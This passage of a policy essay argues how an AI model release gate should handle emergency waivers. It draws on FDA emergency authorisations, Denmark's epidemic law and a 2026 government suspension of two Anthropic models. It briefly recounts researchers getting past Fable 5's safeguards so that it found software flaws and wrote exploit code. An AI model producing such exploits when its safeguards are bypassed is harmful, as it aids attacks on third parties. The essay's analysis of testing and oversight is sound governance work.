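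Judges sometimes examine the facts behind a claim of national security. In February and March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the government labelled the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government in August, calling its supporting record "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she found the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with Anthropic inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. She wrote that an "empty invocation of national security" was "not a blank check" to punish critics. Fortune (2026) noted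 that a narrower case, over a different rule, was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington.

That case concerned action against one company, not a declared emergency, so it may not show how a court would treat a president's declaration. It does show the value of making officials produce a record. A gate statute could require officials to record the evidence for any waiver before the model is released.

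### Denmark's epidemic law

Denmark gives its parliament a more direct role. Under its 2021 Epidemic Act, the health minister must consult a parliamentary committee before imposing major restrictions or classifying a disease as a critical threat to society, and cannot go ahead if a majority of the committee objects. In urgent cases the minister can act first and consult the committee afterwards, but must withdraw the measure if a majority then objects.

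This arrangement lets legislators stop a measure without passing a new law, and a committee can meet much faster than a whole parliament. The check is stronger in Denmark than it would be in some countries, because Danish governments often lack a majority and need opposition votes. A government with a secure majority would probably control the committee too. The law governs restrictions, so its record is weak evidence of how legislators would treat a request to release something sooner. The United States could not copy the committee's veto directly because of *Chadha*.

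### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government used a much less formal procedure when it acted against two Anthropic models in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Hellard writes in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* that Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised broader concerns about advanced models with US officials. Rasser says the official who received the findings was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Rasser calls Amazon a competitor,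 but Amazon also offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it also stood to lose from a shutdown.

After about 24 hours of hurried discussions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

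Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later tested the Amazon finding on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but the government has published no competing finding. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that officials cited no expert-led evaluation and that the industry had no public standard for what makes a model too dangerous.

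The legal basis was also uncertain. The government relied on export control law, which required no declaration of emergency. Cato argues that developers could not reasonably have expected this use of the law, although the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* had already listed export controls among the more promising legal tools for overseeing AI. Rasser thinks it is unsettled whether those controls cover a foreign user who sends questions to a model on an American server, since the software never leaves the country.

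Legion LegalTech, a customer in California that makes software for lawyers, asked a court to decide. It sued in Washington on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

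The court never ruled on the directive. On 26 June the government let a limited set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments that included earlier government access to new models and computing power for government research. Anthropic also added a filter that it says blocks, in more than 99% of cases, the technique Amazon found. Legion then dropped its suit, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

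### The same procedure for an early release

The shutdown tightened controls, and there is a reasonable case for letting officials do that quickly on a credible warning. But suppose the same officials could loosen a gate in the same way. On day 12 of the grid review, the developer's chief executive calls the treasury secretary and says that the model can restore power. By the next evening, the commerce secretary has signed a letter that waives the remaining tests and gives no details of the evidence. Eighteen days later, the commerce secretary withdraws the letter.

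When the government withdrew the Anthropic letter, users got their models back, although businesses such as Legion had lost time and perhaps customers. Withdrawing a waiver would not undo an attack that someone had carried out with the model while it was in force.

A lawsuit would also be harder to bring. American federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury. Legion could name the employees who had lost access, but people endangered by a hasty release usually can't show in advance that they will be the ones harmed. The developer would have no reason to challenge a decision in its favour, and a short waiver might end before a judge ruled on it.

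Lifting the controls on 30 June was a loosening decision, and officials published no finding to support it either. The main public evidence comes from Anthropic, which says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, an independent check before 12 June might have prevented the shutdown.

Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review for acute threats, followed by a temporary order that would lapse unless the government produced a written determination within 30 days. The deadline protects developers from unjustified restrictions. If the same timetable applied to a waiver, however, the model could be released up to a month before anyone had to justify the decision. A power to relax the gate therefore requires a written finding before the release, even if that finding is only a page long.

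### Defining the trigger

A gate statute can also limit the declarer by defining the trigger, the event that allows an emergency exception. Three cases are good tests of a definition: attackers are blacking out the grid, a foreign rival has released a model as capable as the one under review, or intelligence analysts forecast that a rival will take the lead within six months.

IEEPA's trigger would let a determined president act in all three cases. President Trump declared an emergency over trade deficits that he called "large and persistent", even though the statute requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The blackout might be the hardest case to fit under it, because the threat must come largely from abroad and investigators may not know for days who is attacking.

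The Homeland Security Act has a narrower trigger for federal cyber assistance. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, suggest using it when a new model creates a cyber danger. The Commerce Department's testing centre would report what the model can do. If the director of the federal cybersecurity agency then judged that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", that finding would release money to help defenders. The proposal gives reporting and declaring to different bodies, and it does not relax any review.

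If that wording were the trigger for relaxing the gate, it would cover the blackout but probably not the six-month forecast, which describes no specific incident. The rival's release is harder to classify. A significant incident includes one likely to cause demonstrable harm to the national security or economy of the United States, and Ball and Frazier think the mass deployment of a model with strong cyber skills would probably qualify. On that reading, every powerful foreign release could become a reason to relax the American gate.

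A stricter trigger might require a power cut affecting at least a million people for six hours, confirmed by the electricity regulator, plus a finding by the technical body that the model is likely to help. Without the second requirement, a hurricane that caused such a power cut could relax the gate for a model that has nothing to do with electricity.

With objective triggers of this kind, outsiders can check whether the event happened, and judges who hesitate to second-guess a president's view of national security can still apply a number set in a statute. Such triggers also make it harder to turn an ordinary policy dispute into an emergency. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how calling an issue an existential threat justifies exceptional measures and moves decisions to a smaller group, away from normal debate. It argues that this is already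 happening with access to advanced AI, partly because the American review uses a classified threshold.

The objection is that real crises will not match the list. Attackers might be inside the grid's control systems while the lights are still on, so the six-hour test would block help that could prevent the blackout. They might attack water treatment instead. Officials may stretch or ignore a trigger that is obviously too narrow, and either would weaken the gate for later cases.

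A rival's release raises a separate difficulty, because someone must decide whether the two models are equally capable. In June, Anthropic and the government could not agree on whether Fable had shown any ability that other public models lacked. If the release of an equal model can relax the gate, the technical body would need to run the same tests on both models, and the developer's comparison should not be enough.

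The three cases also leave different amounts of time for a decision. The blackout may justify letting one official act within hours. A rival's release allows at least a few days for testing, and a six-month forecast leaves time for Congress to change the law in the ordinary way. A statute could therefore reserve the fast exception for a short list of events and require a vote of Congress for anything else. Congress can move quickly, as it did when it authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A vote would put the decision on record, but a frightened legislature might not scrutinise it much. Only one member of either house voted against the 2001 authorisation. If an attack was not on the list, the exception would have to wait for a vote, and people could die because of the delay.

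## Did drug review keep its core checks when it was sped up?

Even after an emergency is declared, US drug law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to judge each product before it is released. The FDA also has faster reviews for ordinary times, and researchers have tracked what happened to the drugs that went through them.

A company must normally show that a drug is safe and works for its intended use, usually through large trials in patients. Priority review requires the same evidence, but the FDA aims to decide in six months instead of the standard ten. Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, the company can instead show that the drug improves a marker reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as tumour size. It must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better. An emergency use authorisation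 has a lower standard of proof, and the FDA can grant one only after an emergency declaration.

### What an emergency use authorisation requires

The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* lets the health secretary declare, on any of four grounds, that circumstances justify emergency authorisations. The homeland security secretary can find a heightened risk of attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent. The defense secretary can find a similar risk to American forces. The health secretary can find a public health emergency that affects national security, or the government can identify a "material threat" under a separate law. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA's Related Authorities* notes that the health secretary can make both the finding and the declaration, two roles that a cautious drafter would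 separate.

The statute gives the power to authorise products to the health secretary too, but in practice the FDA exercises it. For each product, it must conclude that:

- the disease is serious or life-threatening;
- it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective";
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks;
- no adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

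The FDA must consider data from controlled trials "if available". It can authorise a product without such a trial, so trials are not a core check under this law.

When the FDA authorises an unapproved product in an emergency, it must ensure, as far as the emergency allows, that doctors and patients know what is still uncertain about the product, that patients know they may refuse it, and that someone reports harmful effects. It can limit who distributes the product and who receives it, and it can waive rules on manufacturing quality. It must promptly publish each authorisation with its reasons. The authorisation lasts until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it. The U.S. Code also commits these decisions to "agency discretion", which leaves courts little room to review them. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) write that the lower standard gives the FDA flexibility in an emergency but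 lets products onto the market with weaker data on safety and effectiveness.

### Hydroxychloroquine

On 19 March 2020, six days after declaring a national emergency over COVID-19, President Trump said that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine "could be a game changer". FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn was standing beside him. Two days later, Trump demanded on Twitter that doctors start using it immediately. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine and a related drug, chloroquine, on 28 March. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House panel led by Democrats, published this chronology in an August 2022 report on White House pressure on the agency.

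The evidence was thin. The FDA (2020) later listed laboratory experiments, a brief report on 100 patients in China with an unspecified comparison group, and a French survey of 20 patients that did not assign treatment at random. The agency limited the drugs to hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial, because doctors could watch those patients for side effects. It also had reason to think the risk was tolerable, since doctors had used both drugs for decades and were already prescribing them widely for COVID-19.

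The applicant was another part of the government, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which develops and buys medicines for emergencies. The drugs came from the national stockpile. Rick Bright, then the authority's director, objected that some imported doses came from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had not inspected, according to Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020). The government transferred him to another agency, and he sought his job back. The FDA said it had sampled and tested the imported drugs.

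The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days. Some of its reasons came from trials that had not reported in March. A randomised trial of 150 patients found that hydroxychloroquine did not clear the virus any better than standard care, and a much larger trial found no survival benefit. But FDA pharmacologists also reassessed laboratory studies the agency had used in March. They concluded that the authorised doses would leave too little free drug in the lungs to act on the virus, and that a high enough dose would be too toxic. A fuller review might have found this before the authorisation.

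The White House wanted the drug authorized again, and Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser, repeatedly pressed Hahn to do it. Hahn later said the pressure had been inappropriate. According to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, Steven Hatfill, a White House volunteer, drafted a new application and passed it to a hospital group in Detroit, which submitted it on 6 July. The FDA refused it in August.

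That refusal meets the three conditions for a check that held: the agency reviewed the request, said no, and kept to its answer against the president's wishes. The March review doesn't clearly meet the second condition. The FDA had the legal power to refuse, but it had published no standard for COVID-19 drugs showing what evidence it would reject, and it lacked the trial results it could cite by August.

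### The vaccine guidance

For vaccines, the FDA chose its standard before it had any results. In the summer of 2020, it decided to ask for a median of two months' follow-up after the final dose, meaning that at least half the trial's participants had been observed for that long. Hahn said the agency based the period on published research and its own experience of when side effects appear. The FDA informally told the companies about the requirement while they were still setting up their large trials.

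In September the FDA sent the formal guidance to the health department and the White House for clearance. The leading vaccines needed two doses several weeks apart, so the two months of follow-up made an authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November very unlikely. White House chief of staff Mark Meadows and other officials objected to the follow-up requirement. On 23 September, Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it. Hahn told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that he resisted changes partly because the press would report them and the public would trust the vaccines less.

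The FDA instead published its advice to companies in an appendix to the briefing papers for a 22 October open meeting of its outside vaccine advisers. Such meetings require briefing papers, and the FDA posted these on 6 October without first asking the White House for approval. Mezher's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) reports that the full guidance came out hours later. The White House's clearance of the guidance surprised senior FDA officials, according to a New York Times account in KFF Health News' *FDA Sets Stringent Vaccine Approval Standards After White House Reverses Its Block*. GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020) reports that two administration officials disputed that anyone had blocked the guidance and said it had simply completed its review. Hahn's testimony and the agency's emails make it hard to accept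 that explanation as complete.

The guidance also asked for safety data on well over 3,000 vaccinated people and at least five severe COVID-19 cases in the placebo group, to help assess whether the vaccine made the disease worse. The FDA promised a public advisory meeting before any authorisation. Peter Marks, who ran its vaccine centre, allowed slight flexibility on timing, saying a median follow-up of seven weeks would not be a problem. Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020) noted that the guidance was not binding.

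### Three weeks for the Pfizer vaccine

Pfizer and its partner BioNTech applied on 20 November, once they had the two months of data. The FDA's advisers met in public on 10 December and voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention. That evening, Hahn told Meadows that the agency had decided to go ahead.

The next morning Trump demanded on Twitter that Hahn release the vaccines. Meadows called Hahn and, according to press reports, threatened his job if the authorisation did not come that day. Hahn recalled Meadows making an unfinished remark that might have been about his job. The FDA issued the authorisation later that day, 11 December, 21 days after the application. The pressure may have sped up the paperwork, but the agency had already decided.

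The December decision does not by itself show that the FDA would have refused a bad vaccine, because it was the decision the White House wanted. The October guidance is better evidence, because its follow-up period stayed in place even though the White House disliked it, and no company applied before meeting it.

### Why the vaccine standard survived

Political pressure was strong in both cases, but in March nobody had to change a published standard to authorise hydroxychloroquine. The law required only that the drug "may be effective", and the agency had not said what that meant. Every vaccine maker already knew the two-month rule, so an official who wanted to shorten it to six weeks would have had to ask for the change, and reporters would have noticed.

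The companies' interests also helped preserve the checks. They hoped to vaccinate hundreds of millions of healthy people, and a harmful vaccine could have damaged the rest of their business. In September, nine vaccine developers jointly pledged to apply for authorization only after a large trial had shown their product to be safe and effective. AstraZeneca paused its trials that month after one volunteer fell ill. Hydroxychloroquine was a cheap generic drug and the government was the applicant, so no company had its reputation at stake in the same way.

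The advisory meeting gave the FDA a forum that the White House did not control, but advisers cannot stop an authorisation. In 2021, the FDA granted accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, although none of its outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed it worked.

The FDA's decision on plasma from recovered COVID-19 patients came between these two cases and fits the same explanation. The agency authorised the plasma as a treatment on 23 August 2020, the day before the Republican convention, after officials at the National Institutes of Health had questioned the data and Trump had complained about delay. Hahn then told the public that the plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 sick patients. This was badly wrong, and he apologised the next day. The agency had set no numerical standard for plasma like the one it later published for vaccines.

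These are only a few decisions by one agency in one year, and other differences may explain the results. Large vaccine trials were already under way, so waiting a few weeks was certain to produce useful data, whereas in March doctors had no proven treatment and no good trial to wait for. Regulators also normally demand more of a product for healthy people. The vaccine standard was also legally fragile, because the guidance was not binding, the health secretary could have taken back the decision, and a court would probably not have intervened. Hahn later said the government should seriously consider making the FDA independent of the health department.

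A release gate could copy what worked in drug review and make it legally binding. The agency would publish its minimum tests before any crisis, and the law would let it publish its findings without approval from the officials who want the release.

### Deadlines and later safety problems

The emergency decisions drew the most attention, but the FDA has worked under time limits since a 1992 law introduced fees that drug companies pay to fund reviewers. In return, the agency commits to deciding most applications by fixed dates.

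Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues compared drugs that the FDA approved within two months of the deadline set by Congress with other drugs. In their first results, published in March 2008, 14% of the 97 drugs approved near the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the other 216, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. A severe problem meant withdrawal from the market or a new "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. The FDA objected that the data contained errors, and its own figures showed a smaller difference that was not statistically significant, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*.

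Carpenter accepted his mistakes and reran the analysis. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the corrected rates as 15% of 88 drugs near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. The first rate is still three times the second, but the rates represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result noticeably.

The larger difficulty is that the safety problems may have caused the late decisions rather than resulted from them, because reviewers may take longest over drugs that already worry them. Carpenter acknowledged that nobody could show for any single drug that two more months would have helped. He suggested that Congress rely less on deadlines and more on extra staff.

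In a later study with more data, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals cluster just before the deadline and that these approvals are linked to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study left out obvious alternative explanations and that its data contained clear errors.

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and counted withdrawals, new black box warnings and safety communications. About a third had at least one such event. The rate was 1.9 times as high for drugs approved close to the review deadline and 2.2 times as high for accelerated approvals. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. A short review may therefore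 indicate an easy case, and the danger may lie in hard cases whose reviews are still unfinished at the deadline.

The FDA's deadlines are also less risky than some proposed for AI, because a drug stays off the market if the agency misses one. Under the American AI Security Act, a model could be released if the reviewer missed the deadline, so an overloaded reviewer could let it through without approving it. A gate could instead pause the deadline while a core check is unfinished. Requiring a written reason for each extension would make it harder to delay a model indefinitely.

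### Evidence promised for later

Accelerated approval depends on the company completing the evidence after the drug is on sale. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, which left more than five years for the confirmatory trials. Trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43%). Yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, sometimes because the drug delayed the cancer's growth. Companies or the agency had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved.

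Some of the other 57% may still help patients, since some trials were unfinished and a drug can work without a trial proving it. But patients and insurers had paid for years for treatments whose benefit was unproven.

Withdrawing a drug can be slow even after a later trial fails to confirm its benefit. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. A large confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019. The company contested withdrawal, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023.

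Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, while the company still has a strong reason to recruit patients. Companies must report progress about every six months, and the agency can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently. An AI rule that allowed release before full testing could similarly require the developer to book the laboratory and hand over the model before launch.

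The FDA has since tried to go much faster. In June 2025 it announced national priority vouchers, promising a decision in one to two months for drugs that serve priorities such as responding to a health crisis or making medicines in the United States. Companies submit much of their material early, and a team from across the agency meets to decide. The FDA says it keeps its usual standards and can take longer if an application is incomplete.

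The FDA named the first voucher recipients in October 2025 and approved the first voucher drug that December. Some vouchers accompanied agreements with the White House on drug prices, which gives politicians an interest in which products are reviewed first. It is too early to know whether the voucher reviews miss more safety problems, because such problems can take years to appear. Among the drugs that Downing and colleagues followed, the median time from approval to the first safety event was about four years.

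### The case for speed

Slow review also kills people, because some patients die while waiting for an effective drug. These deaths do not appear in the FDA's records of side effects, so a study of safety problems alone leaves out the harm from delay.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues compared the benefits and harms of faster drug reviews in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008). They estimated that faster reviews under the 1992 law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the harm was 56,000 years of life lost to drugs that the FDA approved under the law and that later left the market for safety reasons. The result depends on how much each new drug improved on existing treatments, which is hard to measure, but even a much smaller benefit could have outweighed the harm.

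The benefit can be far larger in an epidemic. A 2022 modelling study by Oliver Watson and colleagues in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year of use, counting only officially reported COVID-19 deaths. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020, nine days before the United States, after reading the trial data as they arrived. If the FDA had insisted on its usual process of many months, the delay would have led to far more deaths than its three-week review did.

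The vaccine case suggests that an agency can save most of this time without dropping the decisive test. The government paid for doses before it knew whether they would work, and companies overlapped testing stages they would normally run one after another, but they still completed large placebo-controlled trials. With hydroxychloroquine, the FDA saved time by accepting much weaker evidence, and patients got a drug that did not help them.

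### How far the comparison with AI goes

Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested in spring 2026 that the government could vet new AI models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The comparison is strongest on how officials and companies behave. In both fields, the developer knows most about the product and profits from its release, and in a crisis there is more to lose by waiting. There is little reason to expect AI reviewers to cope better than drug reviewers with a vague standard, a tight deadline or a call from the White House. Even the Cato Institute, which opposes FDA-style approval for AI, credits the FDA with an established, technically grounded process subject to congressional oversight.

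Some of the conditions for emergency use would suit AI too. In the grid case, the energy secretary would have to ask whether a model that had already passed review could do the job, because emergency use is allowed only when no adequate alternative exists. The FDA's power to limit distribution could become a rule that only the electricity companies' engineers may use the model.

The comparison with drug review is weaker on the science, because a drug is a fixed compound. Just Security notes that a model can behave differently after further training, in response to malicious prompts or when it connects to other systems. The same article argues that tests of cyber skill are more conclusive than most because a model either exploits a flaw or fails to. A successful exploit is good evidence that a model is dangerous, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it is safe, because a more skilful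 user might succeed with the same model.

Drug reviewers can also compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who did not, and they know roughly when side effects appear. Nobody knows as much about how long a new AI model's dangerous uses take to emerge. Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards on Fable 5 within days of its release, but one case is not enough to set a waiting period.

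AI models also differ from drugs in whom they put at risk. A drug mainly endangers the patient, who can read the warnings and refuse it, whereas a model that helps someone attack a power grid endangers people who never agreed to its use and may not know it exists. Early reports of harm are also less useful if the first serious misuse is a catastrophe. An AI gate therefore needs a core check on harm to third parties, even when the customer accepts the risk.

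AI models can be easier to withdraw than drugs. Anthropic switched off two models within hours in June 2026, whereas doctors could keep prescribing hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 after the FDA revoked its authorisation, because it was still approved for malaria. But switching off a model does not recover the attack code it has already written, and developers cannot switch off downloadable models. A rule based on accelerated approval, which would leave some tests until after release, should therefore exclude downloadable models.

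## Can fast review be built in advance so that no waiver is needed?

The FDA reviewed Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine in 21 days without dropping its main tests, partly because it had set its standard before the company applied. Reviewers of AI models could also set their standards in advance. The argument for this is that officials waive a review when it takes longer than a crisis allows, so a review that takes days instead of weeks removes their reason to waive it.

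### Does speed remove the reason to waive?

In the grid case, the operators want the model on day 12, but the tests run until day 30. A three-day review would help by giving them an answer while the power is still out. But if officials expect the model to fail, they have a reason to skip even a one-day test.

The argument also assumes that reviewers can work faster without losing the tests that matter. Preparing in advance can save the time they would otherwise spend negotiating access, setting up computers and writing tests. Other work is harder to speed up. IFP, a think tank that estimated the cost of the American testing centre's work in May 2026, says evaluators must try different software set-ups around a model to draw out its best performance. They must also read hundreds of pages of its output to learn whether the model failed a test or the test was faulty. Extra staff can share this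 work only if they already know the tests.

The main objection is that once nobody can complain about delay, the pressure will shift to the verdict. This happened at the FDA in December 2020, when the White House chief of staff pressed its commissioner to authorise the vaccine that day. There are early signs of it in AI too. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the testing centre to the White House, and that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might well speed up decisions, but it would also bring the people who run the tests closer to those who want a particular result.

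I still think a verdict reached under pressure is better than a waiver, because the tests have been run and someone would have to overrule or misreport a failing result. That advantage depends on the reviewer setting the pass marks in advance and recording the raw results before anyone discusses the verdict. It also depends on who can dismiss the reviewer, which is a separate problem.

A fast review may also attract developers who have no emergency, such as a company that wants a three-day review instead of a 30-day one so it can launch before a rival. Officials may find it hard to explain why the fast review is good enough during a blackout but not for an ordinary product launch. The statute should therefore say who qualifies for the fast review and which tests it leaves out.

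### What vaccine regulators prepare in advance

Influenza viruses change constantly, so manufacturers update their vaccines most years. The World Health Organization recommends strains for the northern winter each February. The FDA does not require a new clinical trial when companies put the new strains into an already licensed vaccine, because the production method stays the same. This shortcut works well for safety but cannot guarantee a good match with the virus. In the winter of 2014–15, after the main virus had drifted from the vaccine strain, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the vaccine was only 19% effective.

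European regulators went further for pandemics by reviewing vaccine data before an outbreak. Before 2009, companies submitted "mock-up" files for vaccines based on a bird flu strain, and the European Medicines Agency reviewed the manufacturing and trial data. When swine flu spread in 2009, the companies mainly had to add data on the new strain. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic in June, and the European Commission authorised the first two of these vaccines in late September. Researchers later linked one of them, Pandemrix, to narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, in a few of every 100,000 vaccinated children and teenagers. An ordinary trial with several thousand volunteers would probably have missed a risk that small, so the narcolepsy cases are weak evidence against the fast procedure.

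In a rolling review, the regulator reads the data as they arrive instead of waiting for a complete application. The European Medicines Agency began reading data on the Pfizer vaccine on 6 October 2020, eight weeks before the company formally applied, and recommended approval on 21 December.

Rolling review is a better precedent for AI than the strain change. AI developers do often release updated versions of a model that reviewers have already tested, but a little further training can add abilities or weaken safeguards, so reviewers cannot assume that a small update leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of rolling review in the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models. Developers run lighter evaluations at "trigger points", such as a given amount of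 training computation or a stage of development. A government reviewer that received these results would know where to focus its tests before the final model arrived. It would still have to test the final model, which may be able to do things that the earlier versions could not.

### What an AI reviewer would need

The reviewer first needs baseline results showing how each developer's existing models perform on the same tests. In June 2026 Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether Fable 5 could do anything that other public models could not, and shared results might have settled this quickly. Someone also has to write the tests beforehand. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test Scale AI built to help agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry. IFP expects such tests to last many years without major updates. That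 may be optimistic, because reviewers can't use a test to compare models once they all pass it.

Standing access lets testing start without a negotiation. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so its testers can measure what a model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified settings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing on updated terms. All five agreements are voluntary, so a developer could withdraw when the reviewer most needed access.

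Some tests need staff with security clearances and computers that can safely hold a dangerous model. The centre already convenes TRAINS, a group of specialists from several agencies, which *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes as designed for rapid response. Rasser would add specialists on loan from the National Security Agency and the national laboratories, and a classified computing facility. A proposal in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) would instead give the testing to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have cleared staff and secure computers. It suggests planning for $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. Relying on borrowed specialists is risky in a crisis because their own agencies may want them back. In the grid case, the utilities would also need the cyber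 experts who should be testing the model.

The reviewer should also rank its core checks before an emergency, so that nobody has to choose between them during one. Tests for irreversible harm, such as help with a biological weapon, would come first, and tests for problems that a later update could fix would come last. A reviewer with four days instead of 18 would start at the top of the list.

Finally, the team has to practise. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends regular drills and written plans that state what would trigger them. A useful drill for a release gate would give the team three days with a model that other reviewers had already tested in full. Comparing the two sets of findings would show how many dangerous abilities the fast review missed. Officials need that figure to estimate how much protection they lose by hurrying.

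### Rasser's 72-hour review

Rasser proposes a standard 30-day review before release, with third-party validation and written findings. He expects it to mostly overlap with the developer's own testing, so it should delay a launch by less than 30 days. He reserves the 72-hour emergency review for credible, acute threats. The remedy would depend on the problem. A narrow jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) might need only a patch and monitoring, while a dangerous ability behind weak safeguards could justify temporary restrictions.

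Rasser describes the 72-hour emergency review as "claim triage", in which the agency checks one specific claim against baselines it already holds. This is a reply to sceptics who doubt that anyone can review a frontier model that quickly when developers test their own for months. In June, the claim was that certain prompts made Fable 5 find software flaws and write code to exploit one. A team with access could probably run the same prompts on Fable and on other models within three days and see whether Fable added anything.

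Clearing a new model is much harder, because failed attacks are weaker evidence than a successful one. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If reviewers make 3,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards in 72 hours and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be about one in 1,000, so a million similar attempts after release might succeed about 1,000 times. This estimate covers only the kinds of attack the reviewers thought of.

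A wrongful release is also harder to undo than a wrongful restriction. Rasser's 72-hour limit is therefore reasonable for a temporary restriction, but it does not carry over to emergency releases. He cites the centre's record of more than 40 evaluations as evidence that rapid triage can work. That record shows that the centre can test models, but not how many it could clear in three days.

### What the testing institutes can do now

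The American centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP puts its funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The president requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. Rasser put its staff at roughly 30 in July 2026. NIST reported in May that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

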